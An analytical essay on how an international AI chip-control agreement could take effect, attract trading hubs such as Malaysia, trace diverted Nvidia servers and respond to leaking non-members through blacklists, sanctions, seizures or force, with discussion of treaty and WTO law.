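Many treaties take effect only after a minimum number of countries have ratified them. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, ask why governments that know they will be tempted to free-ride agree to such a rule. The two hubs in the example suggest that one reason is that each can sign without risking being the only one to give up its trade with outsiders. Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international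 environmental agreements*, finds that a credible threat of trade sanctions may sustain full cooperation, with no trade actually restricted, if the treaty also has a minimum participation clause to coordinate governments.

Negotiators can make a treaty's minimum membership too hard to reach. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, cannot take effect until it is ratified by all 44 states that took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors at the time, so any one of them can block it. More than 170 countries have ratified the treaty, but it is still not in force because several of the 44, including the United States, China and India, have not. Its monitoring stations already operate and have detected North Korea's tests, but inspectors cannot demand to visit a suspected test site until the treaty takes effect.

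The Montreal Protocol needed only 11 ratifications to take effect, from countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption in 1986 of the chemicals it controlled. No small country could block it, and it took effect in January 1989, less than 16 months after it was signed. A threshold based on countries' shares can still give large countries a near-veto. The Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by countries responsible for 55 per cent of the industrialised world's 1990 emissions, and once the United States had refused, that threshold was hard to reach without the remaining large emitters. Canada and Japan insisted on generous credit for their forests before they would ratify.

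Several deadlines in the draft by Scher and colleagues run from the day it takes effect, but none of its 15 articles sets a minimum membership for that to happen. In practice it would need the United States and China, since they form the Executive Council. The table compares four possible rules for this, using the earlier figures of 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power for the United States and 10 per cent for China.

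| Rule for taking effect | Could it start without China? | Who could block it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six named chip producers ratify | No | Any of the six, and Taiwan may be unable to ratify at all |
| Members hold two-thirds of AI computing power | Yes | The United States alone |
| Members hold 95 per cent of AI computing power | No | Any state or group holding more than 5 per cent |
| The United States, China and states holding half of the rest ratify | No | Either power, or other states holding more than half of the rest |

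A share rule modelled on Montreal's would work oddly for chips, because the United States could meet the two-thirds requirement alone. Raising the figure far enough to require China would give a veto to any other group that held 5 per cent. The last rule seems the most sensible for an agreement that depends on both the United States and China, since it gives named vetoes only to those two states, and the absence of either would defeat the agreement's purpose anyway. Belfield's allied scheme could use the two-thirds rule, as it does not need China.

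None of these rules measures the trade that passes through a transit hub, which may own almost no chips. Negotiators could start the registry when the large holders ratify, and start the trade penalties only when the members also account for, say, 80 per cent of world trade in AI servers. That would protect the first hubs to join from losing most of their customers. But outsiders could stock up in the meantime, as Chinese firms did with memory before the American controls of 2024.

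A simpler agreement might attract hubs sooner. Barrett recommends dividing the climate problem into separate, linked treaties, each with its own means of enforcement, because a single treaty is only as enforceable as its weakest part. A hub that trades chips but trains no large models could join a registry and customs agreement without signing MIRI's ban on research, which it might find harder to accept. The hub would still have to report its chip imports and exports, which is most of what other members need from it.

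### What the MIRI proposal offers

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, concludes, as Scher and colleagues do, that an agreement between leading AI states such as the United States and China could give other states a strong incentive to sign.

MIRI proposes several benefits beyond the chips. Richer members would share costs with poorer ones and give them technical help. The United States and China would do much of the early monitoring, when a few members would have to watch many outsiders. Under the draft, only Executive Council members pay into the regular budget, so a small state would owe no dues, although it would still pay for its own officials. Owners could keep their chips and use them in monitored buildings, and governments could offer cheap electricity or buy the chips.

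The value of shared computing is less certain. The draft does not specify how many hours a member would get, who would decide what counts as beneficial, or whether access would continue if the member displeased one of the founders. A government choosing between shared computing and its own data centre would want those terms in writing. Other proposals collected in *International Agreements on AI Safety* offer a part in a joint research laboratory. Under MIRI's draft, such a laboratory could not develop more capable general models, so it would have to attract states with safety research and narrower applications.

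Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual route to the agreement. The United States and China would begin by exchanging confidential information about their data centres and most important AI systems, and other countries could then make voluntary disclosures in the same format. Binding limits would come later. This lets a hesitant state learn how burdensome reporting is before it commits, but a state that only makes voluntary disclosures has not really joined the agreement.

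### Whether this is coercion by two powers

A small state might reasonably see the offer as a threat. The two largest AI powers would set the rules, refuse chips to any state that did not accept them, and reserve the right to act against a non-member that built dangerous AI.

Several details of the draft support this complaint. A training run of more than 10<sup>22</sup> operations, about a week's work for 16 H100s, would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, either of whom could refuse. The Executive Council could amend the agreement without a vote of the other members, who could only make suggestions. The United States and China, unlike Malaysia, could each block an inspection of its own territory, because a challenge inspection needs the agreement of the whole council.

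The founders would accept the same training limits, and their main reply would be that a single project anywhere could endanger everyone. That argument would persuade only governments that believe the danger is that great. Scher and colleagues assume that most will come to believe it. If so, the trade penalties are a way to stop free-riding on something nearly everyone wants. Otherwise, they would force countries to make sacrifices for protection from a risk they do not believe in, and Barrett's worry about legitimacy and retaliation would fully apply.

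Chinese academics have already made the complaint about the United States alone. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) discusses a US draft rule, withdrawn in March, that would have applied more scrutiny to larger chip purchases. Projects using more than 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have needed security assurances from the host government and matching investment in American AI. The article describes the United States as a gatekeeper and argues that American inspections would turn foreign data centres into something like US "enclaves".

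That objection to inspections would also apply to a registry, whoever sent the inspectors. The complaint about a gatekeeper would be weaker in Beijing if China had half the control. A European or South-East Asian government might find two gatekeepers worse than one, since it would need the approval of both.

Gulf governments have so far accepted conditions on chip sales. The same article reports that the United States authorised sales of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips to two companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in 2025. The Emirates accepted American security terms, including the removal of Huawei equipment, and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years. This suggests that a rich buyer will give up some independence for a large supply of chips. It is weak evidence that the buyer thinks the terms are fair, and Fudan University's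 account of the deal is critical. A registry with published rules could be more attractive than such deals, because the buyer would not have to negotiate each time with whoever was in the White House.

Malaysia's public position is more that of a trading partner than an opponent. "Ours is a trading nation; we welcome investments," Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said of the Megaspeed case in November 2026, adding that he wanted the rules followed. He was not discussing a treaty, but a government in that position might accept inspections fairly readily if its main suppliers and customers did, and it would have good reason to insist on a say in how the rules changed.

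Some of the inequality in the draft is unnecessary. Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty, unlike the draft, lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote to stop it, and the state under suspicion has no vote. Under that rule, Malaysia could ask for an inspection of an American or Chinese data centre with some hope of getting it. The two powers would probably resist, because any member could then request an inspection of their most secret sites. They could more easily give other members some rotating seats on the council, without vetoes, and a vote on amendments.

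## What members can do about a non-member that leaks

Some states will turn down even a generous offer, and some of those will leak chips. Members will usually learn of a leak when a chip turns up where it should not be, and inspectors can then look up its last recorded holder. In November 2026 reporters did something similar with a server rack in Shanghai, using ordinary business records because no registry exists.

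### Tracing the Shanghai rack

A Shanghai company reportedly pledged a GB300 NVL72, an Nvidia rack that weighs more than 1.5 tonnes and holds 72 Blackwell chips, as security for a bank loan. The loan filings gave the rack's serial number. Bloomberg's reporters looked it up in a public warranty database, which led them to the Taiwanese manufacturer, Gigabyte, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026), a minor outlet's digest of press reports. Three days after Bloomberg published, and about a year after the sale, Gigabyte said the serial numbers matched equipment it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 (AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026)).

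Gigabyte learned from the trace who the last known lawful buyer was and roughly when the sale took place. These findings may be provisional, since AFP's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) describes the company as still investigating whether the rack it sold is the one found in Shanghai. Gigabyte does not know how the rack got there and has not named the customer, so outsiders cannot ask whether the customer resold it, lost it or was a front. Bloomberg has said it has no evidence that Megaspeed, whose founder has links to the data centre, shipped Nvidia equipment there.

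Gigabyte also says the rack was a sample and that the company had an American export licence before shipping it, as DIGITIMES's *GB300現身上海爆牽涉其中 技嘉喊冤「我們也是受害者」* (2026) reports. Gigabyte has not published the licence, and the claim is a little puzzling because such sales to Malaysia generally did not need one in 2025.

A serial number in a loan file does not prove that the borrower has the rack, because a dishonest borrower could list one it did not have. But banks have good reason to check their collateral, so the rack is probably in Shanghai.

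The year's delay matters more than these doubts. Even if the 72 chips were only as fast as the older B200, they would amount to about 160 H100-equivalents. On the assumptions used earlier, they could reach the 10<sup>24</sup> limit in MIRI's draft in about ten weeks, so the rack's owner could have completed four forbidden runs before anybody traced it. Gigabyte believes it sent the same customer more small shipments in the meantime. Its customers had given it written assurances against diversion, and no American or Taiwanese investigator had contacted it by the end of November.

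With a registry, inspectors would have known the customer's name from the start and could have asked to see the rack at any time. Location checks might have shown within weeks that it had left Malaysia. But if Malaysia were a non-member without such checks, inspectors would be in roughly Gigabyte's current position, with a name and a date but nobody in Malaysia required to answer their questions.

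The trace also depended on an owner who felt free to show the rack to a bank, which a covert programme would not do.

### The responses available

The table lists what members could do about a leak, from the mildest response to the most severe. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Response | Evidence members would need | Likely effect | Risk of escalation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop selling to the last lawful buyer | One traced chip and no good explanation | Small, if the buyer can find another supplier | Very low |
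| Blacklist firms | Specific facts that suggest a risk of diversion | Moderate, until the people behind the firm set up another | Low |
| Cut the country's allocation | Signs that its government tolerates diversion | Large, but honest buyers suffer too | Moderate |
| Secondary sanctions | Payments or services for a blacklisted firm | Large where banks depend on members' currencies | Moderate to high |
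| Seize cargo | Timely intelligence about one shipment | Stops that shipment | Low at a member's airport, high at sea |
| Sabotage or destroy hardware | The location and purpose of a forbidden project | Delay, of uncertain length | Very high |

### Acting against firms

Of the measures members can take, stopping supply needs the least evidence, because a producer may refuse a customer for almost any reason. Gigabyte has promised to stop supplying its customer if it finds that the customer broke their agreement. The customer could then go to Dell or Super Micro, which may not know about the Shanghai rack. A registry could close that gap if the inspectorate told every producer when a buyer had failed to account for a chip.

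Blacklisting makes the refusal formal and applies it to all sellers. American officials can add a firm to the Entity List if they have reasonable cause to believe that it poses a significant risk of acting against US interests. One Federal Register notice listed two companies, Atempo and EB Teknoloji, over their "significant risk of involvement in the supply or diversion" of goods to Russia's defence industry. The committee that decides can add a firm by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, which makes it hard for a firm listed by mistake to get off the list. An agreement that adopted the same low standard for listing should probably make removal easier.

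Officials already use the list against firms in countries that are not targets. A trade-law summary, *Export restrictions expanded to more Chinese, Russian, other entities*, describes 46 additions, 22 of them in Türkiye, India, Malaysia and Singapore. The reasons included evasive behaviour when American officials checked where goods had gone. On similar grounds, members of a chip registry could list a buyer in a non-member state for refusing to produce a traced chip, without having to prove that it had resold the chip.

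Any blacklist is limited because it works by name. In September 2025 the United States extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026). Six weeks later it suspended the change until 9 November 2026, or later if it extends the suspension (Bureau of Industry and Security, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2025). Smugglers could still get round an ownership rule by putting a new company in a friend's name.

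Blacklisting reduces the leak much more when members trace diverted chips quickly. Suppose members take a year to trace the chips and blacklist the firm responsible, and the people behind it need a month to start another. They then lose one month in thirteen, which cuts the leak by about 8 per cent. If members could trace the chips and blacklist the firm within a month, the leak would fall by half.

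Fines may not deter much either. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-making machines, and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million for sending $126 million of equipment through South Korea to a blacklisted Chinese company in 2021 and 2022. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the legal maximum. If investigators catch a quarter of chip smuggling, which is Epoch AI's median guess, a fine of twice the goods' value would cost smugglers half that value on average, which the usual markup would cover. Prison sentences would add to the deterrent, but only for people a member's courts can reach.

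### Acting against the country

If new firms keep replacing the old ones, members may decide that the non-member's government is the problem. When the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its November 2026 rule, it warned that it would look for countries that "tolerate evasion" and consider import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, a lower status under American export rules and temporary export bans on the people involved.

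Cutting off a whole country is crude because it also cuts off honest buyers. Nvidia's reported freeze on shipments to four South-East Asian countries affects every buyer there, and it was unclear whether it would be temporary (The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026)). In the invented example from earlier, refusing the large buyer would stop a leak of 600 chips a year but deprive honest users of 19,400, or about 32 for every chip diverted. Refusing the small trading hub would deprive them of only 1.5 for every chip diverted. A country-wide cut is therefore easier to justify for the hub, though chips that somebody else bought could still pass through it.

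Members also need to be careful about what they count as tolerating evasion. The seizures at Kuala Lumpur's airport made Malaysia look like a smuggling hub, while a country that never inspected cargo would have a cleaner record. If members cut allocations according to the number of cases discovered, governments would learn not to look for smuggling. Members would do better to judge governments by whether they answer requests for information, inspect cargo and prosecute smugglers.

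Members would have more influence over a leaking state if it believed that better customs work would earn it easier access to AI chips. The United States eased access for the United Arab Emirates in July 2026, when it moved the country into a favoured group under its export rules and approved its government and certain companies to receive AI chips without a licence. The announcement cited the Emirates' commitment to preventing diversion, along with their military partnership with Washington and promised investment.

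### Banks and cargo

Secondary sanctions penalise companies in other countries for dealing with somebody on a blacklist, even if the deal has no connection to the state imposing the sanctions. They usually work through banks. In December 2023 the United States threatened to cut foreign banks off from the dollar system if they handled payments for Russia's military industry. Banks in Türkiye, the Emirates and China started to delay or refuse Russian payments, and Turkish exports to Russia fell by about a third in the first quarter of 2024. Some of the trade later resumed through smaller banks and middlemen.

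Evidence for these sanctions is easier to collect than evidence about chips, since payments leave records and the sanctioning state does not have to locate the hardware. But the sanctions cause resentment, including among friendly states. Since 1996, European Union law has forbidden European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, although many left Iran in 2018 anyway because they valued the American market more. If the agreement included both the United States and China, a sanctioned bank would have few alternatives. If China stayed out, its banks could handle the payments, and sanctioning a large Chinese bank would be a serious economic confrontation.

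Members could also intercept the chips, though this can be legally difficult. In December 2002, Spanish forces boarded a ship called the So San in the Arabian Sea and found North Korean Scud missiles under a cargo of cement. Yemen said it had bought them, and the United States let the ship go because it had no legal basis for keeping the missiles. The following year, the United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, whose participants promise to stop such cargo where their own laws already let them, mainly in their ports and airspace and on ships that fly their flags. It has also arranged in advance with Panama, Liberia and other states to board ships registered there.

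AI servers mostly travel by air because they are small for their value, so airports are the useful places to intercept them. A member can open boxes during a stopover without anyone else's permission and with little diplomatic risk. But its officers need to know which boxes to open, and they can't intercept a shipment that avoids members' airports. A seizure also helps with tracing, because each captured server provides serial numbers that investigators can follow up soon after the diversion.

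### What the law allows

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. Article 35 requires that consent to be express and in writing. A chip agreement therefore cannot require a non-member to register chips, admit inspectors or prosecute smugglers. Members can still agree not to sell chips to outsiders, since that binds only their own companies.

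The United Nations Security Council can bind states without their consent, since its binding decisions apply to every UN member. In April 2004, less than three months after Khan's confession, it adopted Resolution 1540, which requires all states to control exports that could help terrorists and other private groups obtain weapons of mass destruction. The resolution bound even states outside the NPT, although many states have been slow to carry it out. A similar resolution could require every state to report chip transfers. It would need nine of the council's 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France, so it is realistic only if both AI powers want it.

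Trade measures are subject to separate rules under the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members include nearly all the likely trading hubs. WTO members generally may not ban exports to one another or favour one trading partner over another, and they must allow each other freedom of transit. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade makes an exception for action that a state considers necessary to protect its essential security interests, but only in certain circumstances, such as a "war or other emergency in international relations".

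Governments long argued that each state could decide for itself when the national security exception in WTO rules applied. In 2019 a WTO panel disagreed in a case Ukraine brought over Russian limits on transit. It held that panels can check whether an emergency exists, and found that one did. In 2022 other panels rejected the same defence for American steel and aluminium tariffs. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has lacked the judges to hear cases since 2019, so those rulings have no legal force. China's complaint about American chip controls, filed in December 2022, has not produced a ruling.

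A chip embargo against a hostile state with a secret AI project would probably qualify as a response to an emergency under Article XXI of the GATT. An embargo against a peaceful trading hub whose parliament had not yet voted on joining the registry would be harder to justify. Article XXI also exempts action taken under the UN Charter to maintain peace, so a Security Council resolution would help justify an embargo. In practice, retaliation is the larger deterrent to an unjustified embargo, because a state unwilling to wait for the WTO can impose its own tariffs.

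### Whether the danger justifies force

Scher and colleagues propose starting with diplomacy, visa bans and economic sanctions, and letting members disrupt a project if those fail. The harsher measures, called "protective actions" in Article XII of their draft agreement, include cyber sabotage, seizing chips, and military strikes to disable or destroy hardware. A member may use them against any state, inside or outside the agreement, if there is credible evidence that the state is trying to build superintelligence. They are a last resort except in emergencies. The acting state must publicly explain its purpose and stop once the threat has gone.

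As written, this test would not cover a state that merely leaks chips. The target would be whoever was using them for a forbidden project, and members would have to find that project first. Force would also do little about leaked chips, because chips hidden well enough to worry inspectors are hard to bomb.

The legal basis for using force against a non-member is doubtful. The UN Charter forbids the use of force except with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers extend self-defence to attacks that are about to happen, but training a model is not an attack, however dangerous the result might be. The Charter also overrides any treaty that conflicts with it, so members could not grant each other a wider right to use force. The draft asks members not to retaliate against protective actions, but that promise would not bind the non-member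 that was attacked, or its allies.

Supporters of force argue that if one project anywhere could kill everyone, even a war would be less harmful than letting it finish. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote in Time magazine in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike, and should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium he proposed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect great powers to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance even without a treaty, and think the prospect of sabotage would deter such bids.

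Critics object that threatening air strikes would defeat the agreement's purpose, because a government that fears them may decline to tell foreigners where its data centres are and may move its projects underground. Nuclear history gives this objection some support. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid prompted Iraq to begin a determined secret weapons programme. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could then no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

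Under the draft, a member can act on its own judgement, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards. The member could be wrong, as the United States and Britain were in 2003 when they invaded Iraq over weapons that it turned out not to have. Supporters could answer that a harmless state has little to fear from a rule aimed only at superintelligence, and that joining gives it inspectors who can vouch for it. That would be more reassuring if somebody neutral judged the evidence.

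How well a threat of force works depends on the non-member. The threat is believable against a small state, but a small state is more likely to leak chips than to host a frontier project. A nuclear-armed state is more likely to host one, but attacking it could start the kind of catastrophe the agreement exists to prevent. Threats of force therefore seem weakest against the states that pose the greatest danger. They might still deter a rich, non-nuclear state that wanted a large project of its own, though that is a narrower case than either side of the debate usually discusses.

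Sanctions take months to work, but 1,000 H100s could reach the draft's training limit in 12 days. Members would not have time to try each response in turn before a run of that size finished, so the milder responses have to keep chips away from such a project before the run starts.

### Joining, stocking up and leaving

A state might get round supplier denial by joining, buying chips under the presumption of approval, and then withdrawing. MIRI's draft requires a departing state to give 12 months' notice and, during that period, to hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. The state also remains exposed to protective actions after it leaves.

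Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, withdrawal does not cancel duties that arose while the state was a member, so the dismantling obligation still legally applies. But the state has to carry out the dismantling itself, when it has least reason to cooperate, and the chips remain on its territory throughout.

North Korea showed that a notice period can offer little protection. In March 1993, it gave the three months' notice that the NPT requires for withdrawal, then suspended the withdrawal one day before the period ended. In January 2003, after expelling the inspectors, it announced that it needed to give only one more day's notice. NPT members never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. North Korea conducted its first nuclear test in October 2006.

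A state leaving a chip agreement could move much faster, because its chips would be ready to use. Suppose it has 20,000 H100-equivalents in monitored data centres and expels the inspectors on the day it gives notice. On the earlier assumptions, it could finish a training run at the draft's limit in 14 hours and one of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 58 days. A run the size of Grok 4's would take about 290 days, still within the notice period.

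Scher and colleagues acknowledge that letting AI chips exist leaves little time to stop a state that breaks out. They suggest that if members scrapped the chips and the factories, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. They chose the more permissive version to preserve safe uses of AI, and they rely on verification and the political will to act.

Producers could gain time less drastically by leasing chips instead of selling them, much as Russia supplies fuel for Iran's Bushehr reactor on condition that the spent fuel comes back. A lease gives the owner a legal claim, but a government that had already expelled inspectors would probably ignore it. Limiting how many chips any doubtful member holds, and letting it rent the rest from data centres elsewhere, seems more dependable. With 2,000 H100-equivalents instead of 20,000, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would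 take about 19 months, which might be long enough for sanctions to work.
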